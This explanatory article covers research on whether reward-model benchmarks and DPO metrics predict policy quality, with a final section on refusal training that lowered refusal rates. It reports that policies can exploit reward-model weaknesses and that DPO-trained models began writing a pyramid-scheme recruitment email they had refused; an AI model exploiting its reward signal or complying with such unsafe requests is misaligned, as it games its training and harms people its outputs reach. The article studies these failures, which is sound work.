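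The task checks were somewhat less predictive than the human votes, perhaps because voters don't always prefer the correct answer. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the correct code higher in only 44% of the coding pairs, worse than guessing, yet the policy trained with it came third. Among the task-check metrics, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve were the most predictive, and mathematics was the most informative single subject.

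A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories was also more informative than its average accuracy. When the researchers divided the human votes into six categories, such as coding and hard prompts, and gave most weight to the categories where each reward model did worst, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak during training.

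### How much nine policies can show

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena scores. With nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also tried many combinations of metrics, categories and weights, and the highest of many estimated correlations tends to be an overestimate.

The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which came first and second in both accuracy and Arena score. The correlation between the accuracies in the table and the Arena scores is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the Athene models. Four of the nine researchers had also worked on Athene, although this could not have influenced the voters, who did not know which policy was which.

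The experiment's design also made the benchmark's human votes more likely to predict the results of training, because the test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. The benchmark therefore measured the preferences of the same kind of voter who later judged the policies. A developer whose users differ from Arena's should expect benchmark accuracy to predict the results of training less well. A reward model can also agree with Arena voters by following a simple rule, since a baseline that favours the longer response reached 59.8% accuracy, higher than three of the nine reward models.

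RewardBench did worse, with scores that correlated negatively with the Arena scores. But the researchers had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and any correlation is unstable when the scores are so similar. The result also doesn't show that RewardBench would fail to identify a bad reward model.

### Strong prediction of best-of-N, weak prediction of PPO

*RewardBench 2* includes much larger tests of its own scores. For best-of-N, the researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. For each of 113 reward models, the researchers calculated the test results using the responses it rated highest. These results had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores.

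This test used a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The 0.87 therefore applies when there is plenty for a reward model to correct, and the benchmark may be less informative for a developer with a strong policy.

For PPO, the researchers trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1. The 17 reward models fall into three groups:

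| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with training prompts like those used for PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on a different model or trained on different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

In the first group, the reward model's benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy's score. A reward model that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8, and two that scored 60.0 produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.1. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model, which probably made the policies look more alike than single runs would have.

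The other two groups determine whether the benchmark appears to work. The paper lists the 17 reward models' scores on several benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the responses. Those scores give the following Pearson correlations with the PPO results:

| Benchmark | All 17 | Without the three trained on flipped labels | Only the nine in the first group |
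|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| PPE, task checks | 0.78 | −0.72 | −0.44 |

Across all 17 reward models, every benchmark appears to predict the results of training well. RM-Bench's correlation of 0.85 is among the strongest evidence that accuracy benchmarks can predict the outcome of reinforcement learning, but much of that correlation comes from a single reward model, which scored 6.1 on *RewardBench 2* and reduced the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Without the three bad reward models, every correlation is negative, because the five mismatched reward models had high benchmark scores but produced relatively poor policies. The nine reward models in the first group are too few to distinguish any of their correlations from zero.

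Consulting several benchmarks would not have helped much. Their scores for the 17 reward models had correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with one another, so the scores for the mismatched reward models were misleading in the same way on every benchmark.

### Reward models that do not match the policy

Three of the five mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Of all 17 reward models, these three had the highest scores on *RewardBench 2* and the best results in best-of-N sampling, but after PPO their policies scored only 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4. The first score is hardly better than the score before PPO. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the training with a weaker KL penalty.

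The mismatch was subtle, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training. The researchers don't establish why the mismatch matters so much, but they found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built on. This preference may matter more in PPO, which can move the policy further from its ordinary responses than best-of-N does.

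Other results suggest that a shared origin is not always necessary. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different model family than Llama, but it produced the third-best policy in Frick and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used DPO on responses that Llama had generated before training, so the policy could not generate new responses during training that exploited the reward model's weaknesses, as it can with PPO. Wang and colleagues used a reward model built on Qwen2.5 to train policies built on Qwen3, a later generation of the same family, with reinforcement learning, and the policies improved considerably.

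The other two mismatched reward models started from the right Tulu model but were trained only on the Skywork preference dataset, whose prompts differed from those used for PPO. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. Wang and colleagues had a more severe version of this problem, in which reinforcement learning often became unstable or collapsed when they included prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. They therefore used only prompts from the reward model's dataset. They also removed mathematics prompts, which had reduced the policy's score on a mathematics competition by 2%.

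### A case in which the highest score gave the best policy

Wang and colleagues also compared reward models of different sizes, and this time the benchmark pointed in the right direction. All four Qwen2.5 reward models had learned from the same 82,000 preference pairs:

| Size of the reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 92.0% |
| 14 billion | 93.2% |
| 32 billion | 93.6% |
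| 72 billion | 95.2% |

The researchers then used the reward models to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. The largest reward model produced the best win rate on Arena-Hard after a statistical correction for style. Smaller reward models noticeably reduced the policy's performance on Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding. Their rewards depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality and were noisier, so the researchers needed additional techniques, including a KL penalty, to keep training stable.

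A difference of three points on RewardBench therefore accompanied a real difference between policies. But the reward models came from one family and learned from the same pairs, so they differed mainly in size. The benchmark score may have predicted the outcome of training only because larger reward models do better on the benchmark and also produce better policies. Among reward models from different developers, size is a poor guide to that outcome, as the 340-billion-parameter model in Frick and colleagues' experiment shows.

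Wang and colleagues put limited trust in RewardBench, the benchmark they used for selection. In their experience, reward models with low scores usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily produce the best policy. They attribute this partly to the benchmark and partly to random variation in reinforcement learning.

### Choosing a reward model with a benchmark

A developer using best-of-N can reasonably start with the reward model that scores highest on a benchmark. For reinforcement learning, the score is more useful for ruling out reward models than for choosing the best one. In the PPO experiment, the matched reward models that scored 42 or less on *RewardBench 2* produced clearly worse policies, while those that scored 50 or more produced policies that performed nearly equally well. The threshold would differ with another policy or another set of tasks.

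The researchers advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. A developer would start from a model in the same lineage as the policy and train it on the same kind of preference data, adding prompts like those planned for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues' results are a reason to also test the new reward model on pairs of the policy's own responses. If several candidates remain, the only direct way to choose between them is to train a policy with each and compare the generated responses.

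A reward model can also rank high on a public benchmark because its developers tuned it to that benchmark. *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on the new benchmark and the original RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the researchers had trained themselves. The researchers consider this a possible sign that developers had optimized for the original. New prompts reduce this problem only until developers start optimizing for them too.

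Developers have even less evidence about harmlessness. Frick and colleagues removed potentially harmful conversations from their human votes, and the seven best-of-N tests measure skills and helpfulness. A reward model's safety score shows which responses it rates higher when a request should be refused, but these experiments don't establish that a policy trained with it will refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

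## Models trained with DPO: ranking pairs and writing good responses

DPO produces no separate reward model to benchmark, so developers score held-out pairs with the policy itself. They can use its implicit reward, which measures how training changed the probabilities of the two responses, or its ranking accuracy, which depends on which response it is now more likely to write. In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for a range of open models and then tracked it during DPO training.

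### Ranking accuracy before and after preference training

They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset they tested, including the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers. The table gives ranking accuracy calculated both from a response's total probability and from its average probability per token:

| Model | HH-RLHF, total | HH-RLHF, per token | Synthetic, total | Synthetic, per token |
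|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (released in 2019) | 46.0% | 49.9% | 65.9% | 81.5% |
| Zephyr before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% | 78.9% | 94.3% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 79.6% | 95.1% |
| Tulu 2 before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% | 77.8% | 94.3% |
| Tulu 2 after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 77.7% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, pretrained only | 46.3% | 52.1% | 77.9% | 93.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 46.2% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 94.5% |

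Every preference-trained model scored about 60% or less on all datasets except the synthetic one. On HH-RLHF, the chat models did no better than GPT-2, a far weaker model with no preference training. Preference training changed ranking accuracy by less than two points in almost every row, which is within the margin of error of about three points. Scores on the synthetic dataset were already high before DPO, so they are not evidence that DPO teaches ranking either.

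These models failed to rank Anthropic's pairs, perhaps because they had mostly learned from other preference data. However, Zephyr also did badly on UltraFeedback, the source of its training pairs. Each UltraFeedback prompt has four responses, and Chen and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if the model put all four in the right order. Random guessing would get 4.2% of prompts right. When responses were ranked by their total probabilities, Zephyr got 1.5% right before DPO and 1.8% after it.

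Scores below chance suggest that something other than quality determines the order. Chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones, and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. On a set of Reddit comments, where Chen and colleagues found the largest effect for pairs, ranking by total probability gave the right order only about 24% of the time.

### What perfect training would achieve

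Even a perfectly trained policy would misrank some pairs, because the KL penalty ties it to the reference model. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues show that a policy $\pi^*$ that optimizes the RLHF or DPO objective perfectly satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

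If $\beta$ is 0.1 and three quarters of raters prefer the chosen response, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Perfect training would then rank the pair correctly unless the reference model made the rejected response more than 59,000 times as likely as the chosen one. If only 60% of raters prefer the chosen response, the factor drops to about 58.

The researchers applied the formula to AlpacaFarm, a dataset with four human votes on each pair, using values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10. For Zephyr, the formula gave a median ranking accuracy of 99%, while the model's actual accuracy was 42%. Across four models and both ways of calculating probability, actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points lower than the formula's result.

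These shortfalls probably exaggerate how far DPO is from meeting its own objective. Where all four raters agreed, the calculation treats the preference as nearly universal, with odds of about 1,000 to one. But if only 80% of people prefer a response, four raters will still all choose it 41% of the time. The formula also describes a policy trained on the AlpacaFarm votes, whereas Zephyr was trained on GPT-4's ratings of other responses. The test is fairer when a policy is trained and tested on the same data.

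### Why the loss can fall without correcting the order

For that test, Chen and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each. They tracked 1,000 training pairs and noted which ones the reference model had ranked wrongly. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen steadily until then, mostly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

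The DPO formula explains why. Let $c$ be the log-ratio by which the reference model favours the rejected response:

$$c = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

Rearranging the terms of the DPO loss for one pair gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} + c\right]\right)$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the first term in the square brackets is at least zero. The margin, which is everything inside the outer brackets, is then at least $\beta c$. Because the loss falls as the margin grows, the ranking is correct exactly when

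$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this gives the thresholds below. The last column comes from the slope of the loss, which is proportional to $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$ and determines how strongly training still pushes the two responses apart.

| $c$ | Reference model's odds for the rejected response | Margin needed | Loss needed | Push remaining at that margin |
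|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 2 | 7 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 90% |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 54% |
| 50 | $5\times10^{21}$ to 1 | 5 | 0.007 | 1.3% |

In the helicopter example, the reference model was ten times as likely to write the rejected reply as the preferred one, so $c$ is 2.3 and the threshold is 0.585. Training lowered the loss only to 0.645, so the trained model was still more likely to write the rejected reply.

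The push depends only on the margin, which starts at zero for every pair, whatever the value of $c$. DPO therefore pushes no harder on a pair that the reference model badly misranks than on one it already ranks correctly. By the time the margin is large enough to correct a pair with $c = 50$, the push is almost zero.

Large values of $c$ are common because the probabilities of whole responses differ widely. Zephyr's lowest validation loss was 0.496. A pair with that loss is in the right order only if the reference model favoured the rejected response by less than about 84 to one, and two or three improbable words can easily produce a larger ratio.

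Chen and colleagues print some of the pairs that were hardest for Pythia. In one, a user who has been asking about VPN services says they will look at a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph on how to compare providers, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." For this pair, $c$ is 458. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the policy ranked the pair correctly. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the loss on this pair was 3.05, more than four times its starting value.

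Pairs with $c$ close to zero should be easy to correct, but correcting them helps only if the label is right. In one of these pairs, a user wants to put heavy objects inside a piano. The rejected response warns that this could damage the piano or injure the user, while the chosen one suggests calling it a "dumpster fire piano". The loss on this pair rose to 0.86. Given the share of wrong labels that Song and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, the reference model had probably ranked some of the uncorrected pairs sensibly.

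### A wrong order with good responses

The VPN pair also shows why low ranking accuracy isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose a policy replies to such messages with detailed advice 99% of the time and with "You're welcome." 1% of the time. It can word the advice in so many ways that any particular wording has a probability far below 1%. The policy therefore ranks the pair wrongly by total probability, even though it almost always writes the kind of response the annotator preferred.

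Ranking accuracy compares the probabilities of two specific sequences of words, but how often users see a good response depends on the total probability of all good responses. Averaging per token removes much of the penalty on long responses but does not recover that total. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what training does and do not recommend it as a measure of quality, so they also tested whether it correlates with the quality of generated responses.

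### Ranking accuracy and win rate over one training run

Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints while training Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF. At each checkpoint, they had the policy write 500 responses to prompts from the training set, and GPT-4 compared these with the reference model's responses. They also recorded how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

Near the reference model, ranking accuracy and win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that point, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. A developer tracking only the loss and ranking accuracy would not have noticed the decline in win rate.

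In a second experiment, they trained nine versions of the model, multiplying $c$ in the loss by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. This changes the threshold for a correct ranking to $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$. At $\gamma = 0$, the reference model drops out of the loss, and a pair is ranked correctly if its loss is below 0.693. For a pair with $c = 10$, the loss must be below 0.127 at $\gamma = 2$, compared with 0.313 at $\gamma = 1$. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction across the versions with $\gamma$ of 1.25 or more, where the reference model has the most influence.

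The researchers suspect that pushing the margins too far damages a model's writing ability, which comes mostly from pretraining, but their experiments do not establish this. HH-RLHF records crowdworkers' choices, whereas GPT-4 judged the responses. A policy that fitted the crowdworkers' tastes more closely could therefore lose comparisons judged by GPT-4 even if crowdworkers would not consider its responses worse.

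The evidence on win rates also comes from one small model and one dataset. With 500 responses, the margin of error at each checkpoint is about four points, so the general rise and fall is more reliable than the exact position of the peak. The main measurements used training prompts, and the researchers repeated them on the test set with the same model and data source.

### Better classifiers that wrote worse responses

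In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided the mismatch between labels and judge by using one model for both. They trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters, which compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one, and used it to produce all the training labels and determine the win rates. Their four datasets were OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, and conversations from Chatbot Arena.

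The study compared offline and online training of a policy with 770 million parameters. Offline training used the fixed set of labelled pairs, as DPO normally does. Online training first used those pairs to train a smaller preference model. The policy then repeatedly generated two new responses to a prompt, the preference model selected one, and the policy learned from that choice. Both methods used the same loss, IPO (identity preference optimization), which is a relative of DPO.

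At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally gave a higher win rate than offline training. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, clearly so for summaries and helpfulness and by less for the other two. Offline training had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

They then used the policies to classify pairs from the fixed dataset. Offline policies picked the better response in 60% to 70% of pairs, while online policies stayed at or slightly below 50%. With 256 pairs per measurement, the margin of error is about six points, too small to explain the difference. Within the offline runs, classification accuracy and win rate showed little correlation.

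These accuracies are calculated from the implicit reward, not the policy's own probability. Tang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues therefore do not contradict each other, although one group reports 70% and the other reports scores below 50%.

IPO shows how the two metrics can differ. DPO always rewards a larger margin, whereas IPO has a fixed target. In the version in Tang and colleagues' appendix, with a constant of 0.1, a policy meets the target when training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by $e^5$, or about 148. A policy that met this target on every pair would have an implicit-reward accuracy of 100%, but it would still misrank every pair in which the reference model gave the rejected response more than 148 times the probability of the chosen one.

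A policy can classify well and write badly, or the reverse. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, two good and two bad. The dataset contains one good and one bad response, both of which the policy rarely writes. It usually writes one of the other two.

| | Good, in dataset | Bad, in dataset | Good, not in dataset | Bad, not in dataset | Pair classified | Good responses in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
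| Starting policy | 2% | 2% | 48% | 48% | | 50% |
| After offline training | 1% | 0.2% | 55% | 43.8% | Correctly | 56% |
| After online training | 0.4% | 0.6% | 90% | 9% | Wrongly | 90.4% |

Offline training lowered the probability of the dataset's bad response more than that of the good one, which is enough to classify the pair correctly. The loss gave no direct information about the responses the policy usually writes, so these improved only as a side effect. Online training used those responses directly, but it sampled the dataset's pair too rarely to learn which response is better, so the model ranks that pair almost at random.

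Tang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. As soon as an online policy learns about its current responses, it starts to write different ones, so it never trains on a fixed set for long. They also found that no policy, online or offline, could use its implicit reward to pick the better of two of its own responses more often than chance.

### Matching the pairs to the current policy

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training won simply because it produced more varied data. They saved every pair from an online run and used them for offline training. Keeping the pairs in their original order repeats the online run exactly. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy trained on the same data but did clearly worse on most of the datasets. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the pairs need to be close to what the policy currently writes but need not come from its current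 version.

Training on better responses did not close the gap either. When the researchers generated new pairs with the final online policies, which had high win rates, offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting policy. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

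A held-out validation set drawn from the same source as the offline pairs therefore has the same limitation as the training set. It can confirm that the policy has learned to separate those responses, but the policy may rarely write anything like them. All of this evidence comes from T5 models, which were already old in 2024, and from prompts in the training sets.

### DPO loss and win rate as different objectives

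The DPO loss can mislead for reasons other than a mismatch between the data and the policy's responses. In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy, but Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show in *Preference learning made easy* that, of two imperfect policies, the one with the lower DPO loss can have the lower win rate.

Their simplest example has three possible responses, of which the first is slightly better than the second and the third is much worse than both. The reference model writes almost only the first two, so the dataset contains only those. With invented probabilities, $\beta = 0.1$ and a judge who always picks the better response, the result is:

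| | Best | Second | Worst | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 44% | 1% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Trained policy | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.599 | 7% |

Training reduced the probability of the second response by a larger factor than that of the best one, so the loss improved. Most of the probability they lost went to the worst response, which doesn't affect the loss because it appears in no pair. The dataset in this example came from the reference model, so starting with on-policy pairs does not prevent the failure.

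Sampling new pairs throughout training would expose the worst response, but the two objectives would still differ. Zhang and Ranganath compare two policies in a setting where $\beta$ is 1 and each pair has one response from the policy and one from the reference model. Raters prefer the best response to the second-best 90% of the time, and the second-best to the worst 60% of the time.

| | Best | Second | Worst | DPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence |
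|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| First policy | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Second policy | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.64 | 70% | 0.86 |

The second policy has the higher win rate and has moved slightly less far from the reference model, but its loss is worse because it is overconfident. It has made the worst response so rare that its implicit rewards give the second response a 97% chance of beating the worst, although raters would choose the second only 60% of the time. The DPO loss penalizes this inaccurate prediction, but users benefit from seeing the worst response less often.

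Zhang and Ranganath conclude more broadly that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. They start from two requirements. If two models each give a single fixed response, the evaluation must favour the model whose response raters are more likely to prefer. It must also weight prompts and responses by how often they occur, including how often the model writes each response. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities before averaging, meets both requirements. Held-out accuracy fails the second because the dataset determines how much each prompt and response counts.

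The proof is valid if its requirements are accepted, but its conclusion depends mostly on the second one. A developer concerned with harmlessness might reasonably give a rare and dangerous response far more weight than it would get based on its frequency alone. Zhang and Ranganath would correctly count this weighting as an assumption from outside the preference data, but that is not a reason to avoid it.

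Optimizing win rate directly is also harder than the theory suggests. In experiments that trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and on OpenAssistant conversations, a model both labeled the preference pairs and judged the responses. Methods that directly optimize win rate, including RLHF, often fell well short of what they should have achieved. On HH-RLHF, their win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. Across these runs, a lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate, as expected when the loss is built from the win rate.

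### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers save many checkpoints during a DPO run and must choose one to release. The usual rule in machine learning is to take the one with the lowest validation loss, but that checkpoint came too early for Zephyr and too late for Pythia. Zephyr reached its lowest validation loss early in the first pass through the data, and its responses were still improving two passes later. Pythia's win rate began to fall before its validation loss reached its minimum. Stopping a little earlier or later than the point of lowest loss would therefore help one model and harm the other.

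The two runs differed in several ways that could explain this. Zephyr was the larger model, and GPT-4 both rated its training data and judged its responses. Pythia was trained on crowdworkers' preferences, but GPT-4 judged its responses. Two runs are too few to tell which difference mattered, so developers have no reliable way to correct the validation loss for their own model.

Implicit-reward accuracy is no better a criterion for choosing checkpoints, because it correlated little with win rate in Tang and colleagues' offline runs. The win rates of their offline policies also rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, so the last checkpoint is not a safe default either. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate.

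When a developer chooses the checkpoint with the highest win rate, chance tends to inflate that win rate. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true win rate of 50%, and the developer tests each on its own set of 500 prompts. The best of the ten will score about 53.4% on average, by luck alone. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this effect but does not remove it. The developer should therefore choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its win rate on another.

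A developer can reduce the work of evaluation by using validation loss to discard runs that have failed to learn or have a setup fault, then generating responses only for a handful of checkpoints spread across the remaining runs. This matters most for models that use tools, since a single answer can take dozens of steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* that training their agents and evaluating each checkpoint nearly exhausted their computing budget. Their main experiments use supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, but running an agent takes the same amount of computation after either.

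Those experiments also show why a developer should record more than the quality of the final answer. Two versions of the agent answered almost the same share of questions correctly (48.2% and 48.1%), but the second used twice as many tokens and was two to three times as likely to continue until it hit the limit of 128 rounds.

The best checkpoint for helpfulness may also differ from the best for harmlessness. Tang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each and noticed that harmlessness generally took fewer steps to learn. If the same is true when one policy learns both, a checkpoint chosen by its win rate on ordinary requests could already have started getting worse on harmful ones. Developers can check this by generating responses to both kinds of prompt at each candidate checkpoint and keeping the two results separate.

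## Refusal training that reduced refusals

Training meant only to make a model harmless can make it more harmful. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. The loss fell, as it should, but both models refused fewer unsafe requests than before.

### DPO on pairs of refusals

The researchers chose Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. They took 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusal behaviour, and set 15% aside for testing. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to pick the preferred response when both had the same label.

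One pass of DPO had the following effect on the training requests:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change in log-probability of chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48 |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test requests. For example, Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after training.

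For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. In the pyramid-scheme pair, both declined and asked whether the model could help with something else. A preference between two such replies gives the model no information about whether to refuse. Refusal rates also fell when the researchers broke ties at random, and when they trained only on pairs of two refusals. The result therefore isn't explained by the reward model favouring the more helpful answer when both responses complied with an unsafe request, though it may have done so.

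The training was short, with one pass taking only about 12 updates of 32 pairs each. The researchers tried several learning rates and used the largest one at which the loss still ended below its starting value. A lower rate might have done less damage, but a developer who chose the rate the same way would have seen no sign of the damage in the loss.

### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. It also occurred during Zephyr's training. The lost probability must go to other responses, and displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one.

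In an invented example, a pair consists of two refusals, A and B. The model can also write a harmful answer, C, and all its other responses are refusals too. The table shows two possible results of training:

| | Reference model | Harmful result | Harmless result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen refusal A | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Rejected refusal B | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful answer C | 10% | 80% | 1% |
| All other responses | 60% | 13% | 92% |
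| **Total for refusals** | **90%** | **20%** | **99%** |
| Implicit-reward accuracy | | Correct | Correct |
| Ranking accuracy | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.616 | 0.616 |

Both results halve the probability of A and cut that of B to a tenth, which lowers the loss and corrects the ranking. One model now writes the harmful answer 80% of the time, but the loss and both accuracies are the same for both models because they depend only on A and B. The fall in A's probability doesn't distinguish them either. The KL divergence from the reference model may not look alarming, since it is about 1.4 for the harmful result, less than for best-of-16 sampling.

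A developer needs to know the total probability that the model refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates it by summing the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". This takes less compute than generating responses, but it misses refusals that begin with other phrases and wrongly counts responses that apologise and then comply.

### Why similar responses cause displacement

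If a model could adjust the probability of each response separately, DPO would always make the chosen response more probable. For a softmax policy with one adjustable number per response, its log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$1-\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

which is never negative. In a language model, however, all responses share parameters. The model turns the prompt and the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ has a vector of its own, $W_z$, and the token becomes more probable the better the two vectors align. For responses of a single token, Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of any token outside the pair changes at the rate

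$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x)=K\,\big\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big\rangle+c$$

where $K$ is positive and both $K$ and $c$ are the same for all these tokens. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens. If those two have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction can favour a token with the opposite meaning.

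Suppose each word's vector is a single number measuring how negative the word is, with 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it in the direction 1 − 2 = −1, away from negative words. If the model starts with a probability of 80% for "No" and 10% for each of the others, a shift of one unit gives 51% for "No", 2% for "Never" and 47% for "Yes". Judged on the training pair alone, the model seems to have improved, since "No" is now 22 times as likely as "Never" instead of eight times.

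The researchers found this effect in OLMo-1B, a small open model, when they trained it on one prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average. But by step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front of it, which means the same as the chosen answer. In Gemma-2B, "No" gained the most probability in the first five steps. These one-word tests show that a model can move toward the opposite answer, but they don't show that it will stay there. The refusal experiment is stronger evidence because those models were still complying when training ended.

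For longer responses, the researchers derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The score was tested on UltraFeedback by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the fall. A pair can therefore lower the probability of its chosen response even if its two responses are worded quite differently.

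*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another cause besides similarity, a "squeezing effect" in which lowering the rejected response's probability concentrates probability on responses the model already favours. The effect grows stronger as the rejected response becomes less likely, so it can get worse late in a DPO run.

### Remedies and their evidence

Razin and colleagues tried three changes to the refusal training. They added a supervised loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. They also replaced the pairs with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench, each with one refusal and one non-refusal written by other models. Finally, they kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

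| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen response, Gemma | The same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | −59 | −48 | Fell sharply |
| Added supervised term | +20 | +29 | Did not fall |
| Human-labelled pairs | +55 | +25 | Did not fall |
| Lowest 5% by CHES score | −46 | −28 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

Training on the filtered pairs raised the refusal rate, even though in Gemma it lowered the probability of the chosen refusals nearly as much as plain DPO did. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals. A drop in the probability of the chosen responses is therefore a reason to examine what the model generates, but it does not show that the model's responses have become worse.

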